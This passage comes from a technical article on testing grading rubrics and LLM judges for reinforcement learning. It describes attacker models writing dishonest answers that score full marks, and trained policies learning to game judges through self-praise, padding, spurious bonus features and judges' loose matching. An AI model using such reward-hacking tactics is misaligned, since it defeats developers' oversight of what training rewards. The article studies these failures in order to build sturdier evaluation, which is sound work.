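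Asking the same model for new rubrics changed many individual results. With three to six rubrics per task, the average attack success rate on the hard set was 63% for Opus 4.8, 82% for Sonnet 4.6 and 82% for Haiku 4.5, compared with 71%, 96% and 98% for the first rubrics. Part of this drop is probably a selection effect, because choosing tasks where attacks had succeeded also selects some rubrics that happened to be weak, and new ones tend to be stronger. For 27 of the 45 tasks, some of Opus 4.8's six rubrics withstood the attack and others didn't. A developer therefore has to test the exact rubric that training will use, and may be able to replace a weak one by generating several and keeping one that withstands the attack.

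These rates describe a worst case, since the attacker reads the rubric and is allowed to ignore honesty. In a smaller experiment on 18 hard tasks, a model that never saw the rubric wrote five ordinary answers for each task. For five tasks, none of its answers was honest, so no rubric could have selected a good one. For each of the other 13, the answer with the highest rubric score was honest, although breaking a tie differently could have changed one result. Choosing by rubric score gave a dishonest answer for 28% of the tasks, compared with 44% for choosing at random. An exploitable rubric can therefore still help choose among ordinary answers, at least before training changes what the model writes.

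The attacker's instructions also limit what this test can find. In 2,100 recorded attacks, the attacker wrote 522 answers that violated the certificate, and 514 of them scored at least as high as the honest answer. In nearly every other case, its best attempt at a high score complied with the certificate. The test therefore mostly measures whether a rubric leads a score-seeking model to be dishonest. It would probably find nothing wrong with the refund rubric, because a good email already scores 10/10 and asking for card details earns nothing extra. The attacker would have to try to do bad work to find a fault that a rubric tolerates but doesn't reward.

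### Attack and repair

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give the attacker that job. Their method, RubricArmor, resembles Mubric in repairing a rubric with the help of bad responses, but an attacker writes each response against the current rubric:

1. A model writes an initial rubric from the instruction.
2. The attacker reads the instruction, the rubric and the record of past attempts. It writes a complete answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes what is wrong with it.
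3. The judge checks the answer against each criterion.
4. If the answer gets full marks, a separate quality judge looks at the instruction, the answer and the alleged defect, without seeing the rubric. It decides whether the defect is really there and does substantial harm.
5. A repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would detect this failure and similar ones.
6. The judge scores the answer again with the new rubric, and a reviewer checks that the changes address the defect and preserve the other valid criteria.

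Let *s*(*y*; *R*) be the share of criteria in rubric *R* that answer *y* meets. Let *q* be 1 if the quality judge confirms the defect and *b* be 1 if the reviewer approves the new rubric *R′*. An attack succeeds if

$$s(y;R)=1\quad\text{and}\quad q=1$$

and RubricArmor keeps the repair if

$$s(y;R')<1\quad\text{and}\quad b=1$$

The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted repair. In one example, a response names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. The initial rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the response gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

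Requiring full marks makes the first condition easy to check, but it excludes some serious exploits. Under the repaired refund rubric, a polite email with a false promise scored 12/15, while an honest but curt one scored 11/15. RubricArmor would not count the dishonest email as an exploit, because that email fails a criterion.

A rubric that contradicts itself can also appear safe. Suppose a repair adds a 20-point criterion to the ivermectin rubric for giving no probability that the documents don't support, but keeps the criterion that requires a percentage. No answer can now get full marks, so no further attack can succeed. Yet the unsupported answer still scores 100/120 (83%), while the honest one scores 56/120 (47%). The reviewer might notice the contradiction. Neither of the score conditions would reveal it, but scoring a known good answer in every round would.

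The second condition requires only that the bad answer's score drop, and in a long rubric the drop may be very small. The judge also rescores only the latest bad answer, so developers should keep every confirmed exploit and rescore the whole collection after each change, as with mutants.

### Why the bad response has to exist

Yang and colleagues tested the repaired rubrics on pairs of responses from three benchmarks, divided into nine sets. A rubric was right on a pair if it scored the better response higher, and a tie counted as half right. RubricArmor's rubrics averaged 77.09%, compared with 73.97% for ChasingTail, the best existing method, which refines rubrics by comparing strong responses. RubricArmor led on seven of the nine sets. Models trained on its rubrics also did better in most comparisons.

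Two weaker versions of the method help to explain the result:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Initial rubric without repair | 70.11% |
| Attacker describes a possible defect but writes no answer | 71.69% |
| Attacker writes an answer that meets the rubric, with no deliberate defect | 72.80% |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.09% |

Asking a model what might be wrong with its own rubric raised accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points. On one set of difficult chat responses, it lowered accuracy from 74.67% to 69.08%, perhaps because the new criteria penalised good answers for faults they didn't have. Mubric also did worse when a model invented its own mutation operators. An attacker that has to write a real answer must show that a response with the defect can meet every criterion.

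The two weaker versions' gains add up to 4.3 points, while the full method gained 7.0, so writing an answer and making it deliberately bad seem to work better together. But neither weaker version used the quality judge, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from confirming the defects. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric.

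With the repairs, accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 62.1% to 73.6%, while the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66. Most repairs must therefore have reworded or replaced criteria, which avoids the dilution that comes with adding them.

### Probing without a confirmed exploit

*Rubricon* also uses bad responses to find gaps, in a step called negative probing. A model writes the weakest plausible answer that still meets every criterion, by being vague or superficial wherever the rubric allows it. A reviewer who sees only the instruction and the answer then lists concrete faults. Any fault the rubric doesn't already cover becomes a new criterion.

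In *Rubricon*, completeness probing starts with a model's best attempt at an expert answer that meets every criterion, rather than with a bad response. If a reviewer finds something important missing from that answer, the rubric probably doesn't ask for it. Completeness probing is better suited to finding omissions, while negative probing can also find harmful content that a good answer would never include.

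Negative probing raised the correlation with expert rankings from 0.362 to 0.388, and adding completeness probing raised it to 0.395. Together the two steps added 6.4 criteria per rubric. In one example, a user in rural Nigeria asks whether the anaesthetic lidocaine is available locally. Negative probing added a warning that untrained people should not inject it even if a pharmacy sells it. Completeness probing added advice not to delay urgent care while searching for it.

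RubricArmor has the judge confirm that the weak answer passes and that the new criteria penalise it. *Rubricon* skips both checks and instead removes bad criteria afterwards. It drops a criterion if responses from a weak model meet it noticeably more often than responses from a strong one, or if a model decides that an evasive answer could satisfy it. This pruning raised the correlation further, to 0.408. In the lidocaine example, it kept all five criteria from probing but removed three of the five borrowed from other draft rubrics.

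One of *Rubricon*'s rules for new criteria would have helped with the ivermectin rubric. If a criterion requires a specific fact or number, the model must be able to get it from the instruction, ordinary reasoning or common knowledge. Otherwise, a judge that checks only whether the answer includes a number will reward a made-up one.

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, turn the search into a graded measure. They tested whether rubrics from their method, MRRG, which writes criteria from several evaluators' points of view, are harder to exploit than rubrics written from a single point of view. For each of 400 instructions, a small model wrote both kinds of rubric. GPT-4o then read each rubric and tried to write an answer that met every criterion but was poor in every respect the rubric didn't cover. Finally, GPT-4o rated the overall quality of the answers from 0 to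 10 without seeing the rubrics. A higher rating suggests that the rubric is harder to exploit, because even an answer meant to be bad had to be fairly good to pass.

In one example, a user asks for the investment strategy and history of every company listed on the NASDAQ. The single-viewpoint rubric gives 3 points for listing all the companies, which encourages a superficial survey of famous ones. The multi-viewpoint rubric instead rewards saying that the request is impractical and proposing a way to narrow it down.

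A graded measure separates rubrics that a yes-or-no test would treat alike. A rubric whose worst passing answer rates 6 is much safer than one whose worst rates 1, even if an attacker can find a fault in both. But the procedure doesn't check that the answers pass. If an attacker fails to meet a difficult criterion and writes a terrible answer anyway, the low rating counts against a rubric that would have rejected the answer.

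The four searches differ mainly in what the attacker aims for and who checks the result:

| Search | Attacker's aim | Check that the response passes | Check that it is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleRubrics | The highest score, honest or not | Judge compares it with an honest answer | Oracle with a certificate |
| RubricArmor | Full marks for an answer that fails the task | Judge | Quality judge without the rubric |
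| Negative probing | The weakest plausible answer that passes | Only the attacker's own | Reviewer without the rubric |
| Fu and colleagues' test | An answer that passes but is otherwise poor | Only the attacker's own | Rating from 0 to 10 |

### When the attacker finds nothing

One confirmed exploit proves that a rubric has a gap, but a failed search proves much less. Suppose attacks would succeed on a share *p* of all tasks. The chance of no successes on *n* randomly drawn tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

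$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For *n* = 45, this bound is about 6.4%. If the true rate were higher, 0 out of 45 would occur less than 5% of the time. A developer who attacked 45 rubrics drawn at random from 10,000 and found no exploit could therefore have up to about 640 exploitable rubrics. Getting the bound below 1% would take 299 rubrics without an exploit.

The rubrics that Qin and colleagues copied from the certificates withstood all 45 attacks, but the bound doesn't fully apply to them. The researchers chose the 45 tasks for their difficulty rather than at random. The oracle also used the same certificates as the rubrics. An answer that made a prohibited claim would get a zero from the rubric and a violation from the oracle, so the design partly guaranteed the result. The result shows that the judge could apply such rubrics and that better rubrics are possible for these tasks, but not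 that the certificates are complete.

The bound also holds only for one attacker making a given number of attempts. Qin and colleagues tested two attackers on the same 45 rubrics. Opus 5 exploited 16 and GPT-5.5 exploited 15, but GPT-5.5 succeeded on three rubrics where Opus 5 had failed, and failed on four where Opus 5 had succeeded. Together, they exploited 19, or 42%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since repeating the test under identical conditions changed the result for 3 of 22 tasks, but either way, one attempt per rubric misses some exploits.

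More attempts on the same rubric help, but even dozens can miss an exploit. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, all 45 out of 45 attempts will fail 64% of the time. Real attempts are less independent than this, because a model tends to repeat its ideas. Varying the attacker and asking for different kinds of failure should make a search more informative than repeating one prompt.

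An attacker can also fail because it refuses the task, so refusals need a separate count. In a pilot for the check on answerable questions, Qin and colleagues asked the attacker for a persuasive claim that the evidence was insufficient. It declined in 11 of 36 cases and gave the correct answer instead. A model might likewise refuse to write the email asking for card details, and a developer who counted that as a failed attack would conclude that the refund rubric was safe.

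The last possibility is that the attacker succeeds but the oracle misses it. Under an early certificate for a question about vitamin D and mortality, a flat "no" counted as honest, although the evidence was insufficient to support either answer. The oracle would have passed a dishonest answer, and the test would have recorded no exploit. Qin and colleagues corrected the certificate, but the result still depends heavily on the choice of oracle. Three models given the same 45 attacks found between 15 and 34 exploits.

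## Telling a weak rubric from a weak judge or a bad test

A 250-word email got full marks under the refund rubric because none of the rubric's criteria mentioned length. With real rubrics, the cause is usually harder to see. When a mutant isn't penalized, the rubric may lack a clear criterion for the defect, in which case the rubric needs to be improved. If a criterion does cover the defect, the judge may have misapplied it, and a better judge is needed. The change may also have done no harm, in which case the test needs a different mutant.

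A mutation score doesn't distinguish a weak rubric from a weak judge or a bad test. In Mubric, Yang and colleagues treat every confirmed defect that goes unpenalized as a gap in the rubric, without testing whether the judge was at fault. But a judge can misapply a good criterion. Chen and colleagues trace such errors to the judge model's tendencies and, independently, to the design of the scoring prompt.

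### A procedure for mutants that survive

A developer can take each surviving mutant through four steps:

1. Score it again three to five times and read the verdict on each criterion. If the judge marked down the right criterion but the total barely moved, the criterion needs more weight and the other steps are unnecessary.
2. Show the instruction, the reference response and the mutant to an independent reviewer, who sees neither the rubric nor the scores. If the reviewer doesn't find the mutant worse, discard it as harmless.
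3. Have a different judge score both responses with the same rubric. If this judge penalises the mutant, the rubric already covers the defect.
4. Go back to the first judge, add a criterion that names the defect, and score both responses again. If the mutant now fails and the reference response still passes, the judge can recognise the defect when the rubric asks about it.

The repeats in step 1 remove chance errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* reports that majority voting gains little after three to five votes, because more votes can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

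Suppose a rubric catches 60 of 100 mutants. The reviewer finds 10 of the 40 survivors harmless, leaving 30 real defects. When the rubric names these defects, the first judge catches 24 of them, so 24 of the misses came from the rubric and 6 from the judge. Without the harmless mutants, the mutation score rises from 60% to 60/90, or 67%. The best possible score with this judge is 84/90, or 93%, because it would still miss those 6.

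Swapping the judge gives a more detailed picture. Suppose the second judge penalises 8 of the 30 defects under the original rubric:

| | First judge catches it once named | First judge still misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Second judge catches it with the original rubric | 5 | 3 |
| Second judge misses it with the original rubric | 19 | 3 |

The 19 defects that both judges missed until a criterion named them show the clearest gaps in the rubric. For another 5, the original wording was enough for the second judge but not the first, so the developer can either reword the criterion or change the judge. The 3 defects that only the second judge caught point to a fault in the first judge. Neither change was enough for the last 3, so the developer should try the second judge with the new criterion and, if that also fails, check whether the mutant is really worse.

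The 67% figure is correct only if all 60 caught mutants were real defects. If the reviewer checked those too and found 6 of them harmless, the score would be 54/84, or 64%. The rubric would also have penalised 6 of the 16 harmless mutants, which nobody would notice by reviewing only the survivors.

### Where the procedure can mislead

The criterion in step 4, "Does not say that the credit never expires", is only for diagnosis. It would catch one mutant and almost nothing else, so the final rubric needs a more general criterion. Naming a defect can also make a judge report it where it doesn't exist, as happened with Farrow and colleagues' criterion against fabricated evidence. The developer should therefore try the new criterion on an email that states the credit's true expiry date.

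The judge should assess the new criterion in a separate call. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation (2026)* reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion can depend on which other criteria are in the same call, even for the same response. If the judge scores all the criteria together, adding one might change the result by altering the verdicts on the old ones.

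Rubric faults and judge faults also overlap. In Yang and colleagues' example about how many words people speak each day, the judge penalised the miscalculation only after the criterion was changed to require correct intermediate calculations explicitly. Step 4 would therefore classify this as a rubric fault, although most people would say the old criterion already covered the mistake, because it ruled out major calculation errors. Scoring the mutant with a second judge would have shown whether the old wording was clear enough.

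A judge may also lack the information it needs, which *RubricCraft* (2026) treats as a separate source of grading error. If an email promises that store credit lasts two years, a judge that hasn't seen the shop's terms can't tell whether the promise is accurate. Changing the judge or naming the defect wouldn't help, so a developer following the procedure would conclude that the judge is weak. The developer should supply the terms and score the email again before replacing the judge.

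### Edits that should leave the score unchanged

The opposite check uses edits that preserve quality, such as rewording a sentence or changing "Dear customer" to "Hello". The rubric should give the edited response about the same score as the original. With the same threshold as for the mutation score,

$$\text{false-alarm rate}=\frac{\text{harmless edits that the rubric penalises}}{\text{all harmless edits}}$$

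Without the false-alarm rate, a developer can raise the mutation score just by making the rubric stricter. Suppose the rubric that catches 60 of 90 defects never penalises a harmless edit. The developer adds the criterion "follows the wording of the standard template", which 70% of edited emails fail, whether or not the edit was harmful. The rubric now catches 21 of the 30 defects it used to miss, so its mutation score rises to 81/90, or 90%. But its false-alarm rate rises from 0% to 70%, and training on it would penalise good emails for using different words.

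If false alarms are equally likely on harmful and harmless edits, a simple correction removes their effect. With *m* as the mutation score and *f* as the false-alarm rate, the share of defects that the rubric really detects is

$$t=\frac{m-f}{1-f}$$

For the stricter rubric, this gives (0.90 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70), or 67%, exactly what the rubric scored before the change.

Whether an edit is harmless depends on the instruction. An extra sentence of thanks is harmless in a 59-word refund email, but it would push a 115-word one over the word limit. Edits meant to be harmless therefore need the same independent review as the mutants.

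*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that runs both checks on a judge. It has 16 kinds of edit that should leave the verdict unchanged and 7 that should make it less favourable. Some change the response, and others change the user's question, the instructions to the judge or the rubric, for example by reordering the criteria. A separate model checks the edits that need judgement before the judge sees them. The tool also scores each original several times to measure how much the verdict varies by chance.

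The table gives results for three judges on MT-Bench, where they rated conversations from 1 to 10, and on GSM8K, where they marked answers to school mathematics problems as right or wrong. Each range covers results from edits written by two models.

| Task | Judge | Accuracy on originals | Harmless edits that changed the verdict | Harmful edits detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 54–56% | 5.7–6.0% | 63–65% |
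| MT-Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59% | 11.7–12.2% | 65–69% |
| MT-Bench | Gemma 3 4B | 50–51% | 2.4–2.8% | 47–53% |
| GSM8K | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96–97% | 0.7% | 41–55% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98% | 0.3–0.6% | 49–68% |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 4B | 90–91% | 3.6–3.9% | 9–10% |

A judge can grade ordinary answers well and still be nearly useless for mutation testing. On MT-Bench, Gemma was the most consistent judge but missed more harmful edits than any other. On GSM8K, it graded about 90% of the original answers correctly but detected only about a tenth of the damage.

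The two rates for MT-Bench aren't directly comparable because the audit that Hassell and colleagues describe in detail counted a harmless edit against the judge only if it moved the score by more than one point, but counted any drop as detecting a harmful edit. Some of the detections may be due to chance. The same audit found that reordering the rubric moved 15.9% of DeepSeek's scores by more than this tolerance, compared with 4.0% when nothing changed. One conversation's score fell from 9.5 to 2.0 with the reordered rubric.

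### How training exploits a judge's mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues studied what happens when a policy trains on a judge's mistakes. They compared each judge's verdicts on the untrained policy's responses with the majority view of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Wrongly credited, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
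| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

They then trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate. Under the weak judge, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Policies with two and four times as many parameters showed the same rise under the weak judge in medicine.

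Agreement before training therefore poorly predicts the eventual damage. The weak judge wrongly credited about a tenth of all medical criteria at first, but by the end of training about two thirds of the new credit was undeserved. In the worked example, the judge misses 6 defects even when the rubric names them. These are only 7% of the total, but a policy can learn to produce them more often.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds of mistake. In the refund example, they would look like this:

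| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a refusal and the policy, and the email only refuses |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The judge takes "we hope to see you again" as an offer of credit |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | "Our usual terms" counts as citing the 30-day policy |

The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. A better rubric could prevent some of these mistakes. For example, if "declines the refund and cites the policy" is split into two criteria, the judge can no longer give credit for both when a response does only one.

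On a separate set of responses graded by medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the "exploitation" found under it may be the panel's mistakes. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the experts less. Training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge also raised the score on HealthBench, an outside test, only until step 200, after which the policy lost a quarter of its gain. But Mahmoud and colleagues' other experiments showed that even a strong judge doesn't make up for missing criteria.

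### Testing the judge directly

One way to test a judge is to reverse the meaning of a criterion and see whether the verdict changes. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this for 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with answers from Gemma and LLaMA. The verdict flipped in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for LLaMA's.

The result probably makes the judge look worse than it is. In 82.4% of the Gemma cases and 64.7% of the LLaMA cases, the judge marked both the criterion and its reversed version "not met", which can be correct. For example, if a criterion requires advice to see a doctor and the reversed version requires advice not to, an answer that never mentions doctors fails both.

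Reversing the answer is a fairer test. Bagaria and colleagues had a model write one answer that met a criterion and one that broke it. Across 493 pairs, the judge got both verdicts right in 37.7% and both wrong in 17.8%. Tossing a coin for each verdict would produce 25% of each. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, so the result is weak evidence about current judges. But a developer who ran a mutation test with this judge would blame the rubric for many of the judge's failures.

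Current judges do much better on single criteria. The best judge in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on met and unmet criteria) of 94.7% against human labels for research reports and 89.4% for records of coding agents at work. But judges also caused false alarms by adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain, which is the opposite of the mistakes Mahmoud and colleagues catalogued.

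But accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't show how a judge handles deliberately bad ones. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, tested four versions of a judge for questions about images. All four were about 95% accurate on ordinary answers. They wrongly gave credit in 11.5–15.7% of cases when the answer never stated a final choice, and in 18.0–22.4% of cases when it was written to fool the judge.

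The best version of the judge extracted a value from the answer, and a program compared it with the correct value. The judge was given neither the image nor the correct value, either of which could lead it to credit an answer that the response never gave. A judge can therefore have too much information as well as too little. Programs are also the obvious choice for checking length and format. *RubricEval* (2026) found that all the judges it examined had trouble with format structure, and in Hassell and colleagues' detailed audit, DeepSeek detected none of the format violations.

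### When the reviewer decides the result

The procedure depends on the reviewer in step 2, who decides which mutants are real defects. In their test of exploits on unanswerable questions, Qin and colleagues measured how much the choice of reviewer can matter. They kept the same 45 rubrics, attack answers and judge scores, and changed only the oracle, the model that decides whether an answer breaks the rules for an honest answer.

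| Oracle | Exploits found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 of 45 | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 45 | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 of 45 | 75.6% |

The same rubrics could look fairly safe or mostly broken depending on the test, while changing the judge made much less difference. In a separate test of 60 attacks, three judges led to the same conclusion every time, although only 10 of the attacks involved a dishonest answer.

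It isn't clear which oracle was right. Claude's verdicts had agreed with a human's on 38 of 40 other texts, but the human was one of the benchmark's authors and didn't rate these 45 answers. GPT-5.6 Sol also rejected three of the prepared honest answers, but these rejections aren't strong evidence that it was too strict, because the answers had real flaws, such as leaving out a caution that the rules required.

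The disagreements are still useful because they show which cases a person would need to check. All three oracles found an exploit in the same 15 cases and none found one in 9, which leaves 21 to review. The full set of 270 verdicts cost about three dollars, so running three oracles is affordable. But the oracles can agree on a wrong verdict, because all three used the same written rules and would repeat any mistake in them.

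The score in the worked example depends just as much on the reviewer. If a lenient reviewer discards 25 of the 40 survivors as harmless, the mutation score is 60/75, or 80%, but if a strict one discards none, it is 60%. Anyone who reports a mutation score should therefore say who reviewed the survivors and how many mutants they discarded.

### One model in every role

The most misleading case is when the same model writes the rubric, creates the mutants, confirms the defects and judges the responses. Suppose the model treats as true the false claim that toasting sesame seeds removes all their oil. It won't write a criterion against this claim or use it as a defect. If the claim appears in a mutant anyway, the model will accept it when judging responses and label it harmless when confirming defects.

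In the worked example, if the 10 "harmless" survivors were real defects that neither the judge nor the reviewer recognised, the correct mutation score is still 60%, not 67%. Discarding mutants as harmless makes the score more accurate only if the reviewer can recognise defects that the judge misses.

Software tests can have the same weakness. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, studied an air traffic simulator in which aircraft fly oval holding patterns. One test checked that the pattern's width was within 6% of the expected value, but it calculated that value from the simulator's own speed and turning function. A mutant with the wrong speed made the pattern 24% too narrow, and the test still passed because the expected width shrank by the same amount. When Canedo based the expected value on published flight procedures instead, the test caught 8 more of 46 mutants. Canedo also made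 a sound test depend on the code in the same way, and it then caught 4 fewer of 19 mutants. The evidence comes from a single system, but no test can detect an error that changes the result and the expected value by the same amount.

Using different models for different roles helps if they make different mistakes, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, the errors of three leading judges overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding, so a second judge should expose many of the first one's mistakes. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges (2026)* found that judges of different makes were all too harsh on ELLIPSE, a set of essays with human ratings. Between 88% and 99.5% of each judge's errors were scores below the human one, which shows that several models can agree and all be wrong. Harshness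 that affects every response equally does little harm in a mutation test, because the test compares two scores from the same judge.

In Mubric, one model writes the rubric and judges the responses, and GPT-5.4 does the remaining work. But in half the experiments the judge was GPT-5.4-mini, a closely related model that may share some of GPT-5.4's blind spots. A developer can reduce this risk by choosing models from different companies, hiding the rubric from whoever creates or reviews the mutants, and using programs to check countable requirements. A person should also read a sample of the mutants that the reviewer called harmless, because any real defects that both the judge and the reviewer missed would be among them.

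## Whether a good result before training predicts a good result after it

Suppose a rubric covers every requirement on the list, catches 95% of its mutants and withstands a long search for exploits, and suppose the judge and the oracle made no mistakes. A developer who now trains on this rubric relies on four premises:

1. The defects in the tests resemble the ones that training will produce.
2. A rubric that penalises defects one at a time also penalises them in combination.
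3. The judge stays reliable as the policy's responses change.
4. Each penalty is larger than what the policy gains by accepting the defect.

If all four premises hold, responses with known defects lose reward throughout training and become rarer. Each premise can fail, and the last can fail even when the tests are good.

### Faults that appear only in training

A policy can develop habits that ordinary answers rarely show. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case other researchers saw during training on rubrics, in which the model praised its own answer, for instance by calling its advice the most relevant, and the judge often accepted the praise. In a milder example from the paper, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant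 remark about solubility in acid gets the same 9 points. Someone writing mutation operators in advance might not think of either fault.

The opposite can happen too, when a test reveals an exploit that the model never learns in training. Wang and colleagues added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever a response had one irrelevant feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model eight times, once with each of the four features on an instruction-following dataset and once with each on HealthBench, and also tracked the score without the bonus. In six runs, the model learned to collect the bonus while the other score levelled off or fell. It never learned to in the other two, which rewarded blessings on the instruction-following dataset and the format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that the feature was too rare in those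 two runs for the model to learn that it raised the score. An attacker who knew about the bonus could have exploited all eight rewards, so a 100% exploit rate would not have shown which runs would learn the exploit.

The six exploits began between step 68 and step 478. Wang and colleagues calculated an odds ratio for each feature from the first 60 steps, before any exploit had begun. A ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in good responses than in bad ones. The rank correlation between this ratio and the starting step is −0.83, so the model generally exploited a feature sooner if the feature was more strongly associated with good responses. The correlation is based on only six runs, but a developer could calculate the same ratio for a known exploit from a sample of the model's responses before training.

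It also helps to know whether the policy can perform the exploit. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the format feature 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95%. The format exploit was also the slowest to spread once it began.

Four of the six models that learned an exploit scored lower than the untrained model on the benchmark for their own subject. The other two improved, but less than a model trained without the bonus.

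### Combined defects and a changing judge

Once a response fails a criterion, violating it again doesn't lower the reward further. The repaired refund rubric gives "promises nothing untrue" 3 of its 15 points, so one false promise lowers the reward by 0.20. A mutation test that tried three different false promises separately would catch each one and record a drop of 0.20, but an email containing all three also loses only 0.20. After the first false promise, adding more raises the reward if they make the email seem more polite.

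A single criterion against factual errors would penalise only the first false claim in a response. This matters for long answers, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that responses grew much longer during training and contained more false claims.

The judge can also become less reliable as the responses change. *Rubric Dropout* describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to difficult HealthBench questions. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. On science research questions, Sonnet's score fell 22 points from its peak. Sonnet being harsher by a constant amount can't explain why its score fell while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising, because that would lower Sonnet's score equally at every step.

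Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They show the policy the rubric, sample its answers, and calculate how much less probable those answers are when the policy doesn't see the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. Across four training runs, this measure correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the score from their panel of three strong judges. With a weak training judge, the measure stopped improving partway through, although the training reward kept rising. A developer can use it to decide when to stop a run, but not to predict in advance that the run will go wrong.

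### A reliable judge and a worse model

With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found no upward trend in wrongly credited criteria, so they could examine the rubric's effect with a fairly reliable judge. They had the same panel compare the trained medical model with the untrained one. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

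The ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

A possible reason is that nearly all of the rubrics' weight is on criteria that reward a response for including something. After training, the model met 42.5% of these criteria, up from 27.6%, but its success on criteria about errors and things to avoid slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. These rubrics might have scored well on a mutation test made up mostly of omissions, because criteria that reward inclusion are best at catching omissions.

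The direction was the same in all four main runs. In science, where the strong judge came closest to preventing the harm, the trained model still won only 37.6% of comparisons without the rubric. The evidence is limited because all the evaluators are language models and Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once. They also didn't retrain with a different balance of criteria, so the link with presence-based criteria is a correlation.

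### When a penalised fault still pays

Training can reinforce a fault even if the rubric penalises it every time. Suppose padding an answer lowers its score by 0.05 on a criterion for conciseness, but the extra text helps it meet three criteria, worth 0.10 each, that the concise answer misses. If the concise answer scores 0.60, the padded version scores 0.60 − 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.85, so the update favours padding.

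The padding needn't succeed every time. If a fault costs *c* and changes the probability of meeting criterion *i*, with weight *w_i*, by Δ*p_i*, it raises the expected reward when

$$\sum_i w_i\,\Delta p_i>c$$

In the example, padding raises the expected score if it raises the chance of meeting each of the three criteria by more than 0.05/0.30, or about 17 percentage points.

Mubric, the mutation test by Yang and colleagues, can miss an incentive to pad answers because it starts from an answer at or near full marks, where padding only lowers the score. To see the incentive, the developer has to edit answers that can still gain points, such as those the policy writes before training.

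*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a test of this kind on 300 medical cases. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to mimic those of trained models and recorded how the reward changed. With the usual weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, which is within the noise. If these effects add up, an answer that drops the key recommendation and names one more relevant item without discussing it gains about 6.4 points.

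Training confirmed the warning. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score for appropriateness, measured with separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat of the experiment, most of the decline came within the first 50 steps. One reply to "My baby has a fever" was more than 10,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

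### How well the edits predicted the outcome

The same experiment used seven ways of turning the medical criteria into a reward, so it comes closest to testing whether results before training predict results after it. A protocol-level rubric rewrites the criteria as a few groups, each with a condition that cancels the group's credit. The table shows how much three edits changed the reward before training, and the appropriateness measured after training.

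| Reward | Name an item | Add a needless test | Delete the key advice | Appropriateness after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | +7.3 | +0.3 | −0.9 | 26.0 |
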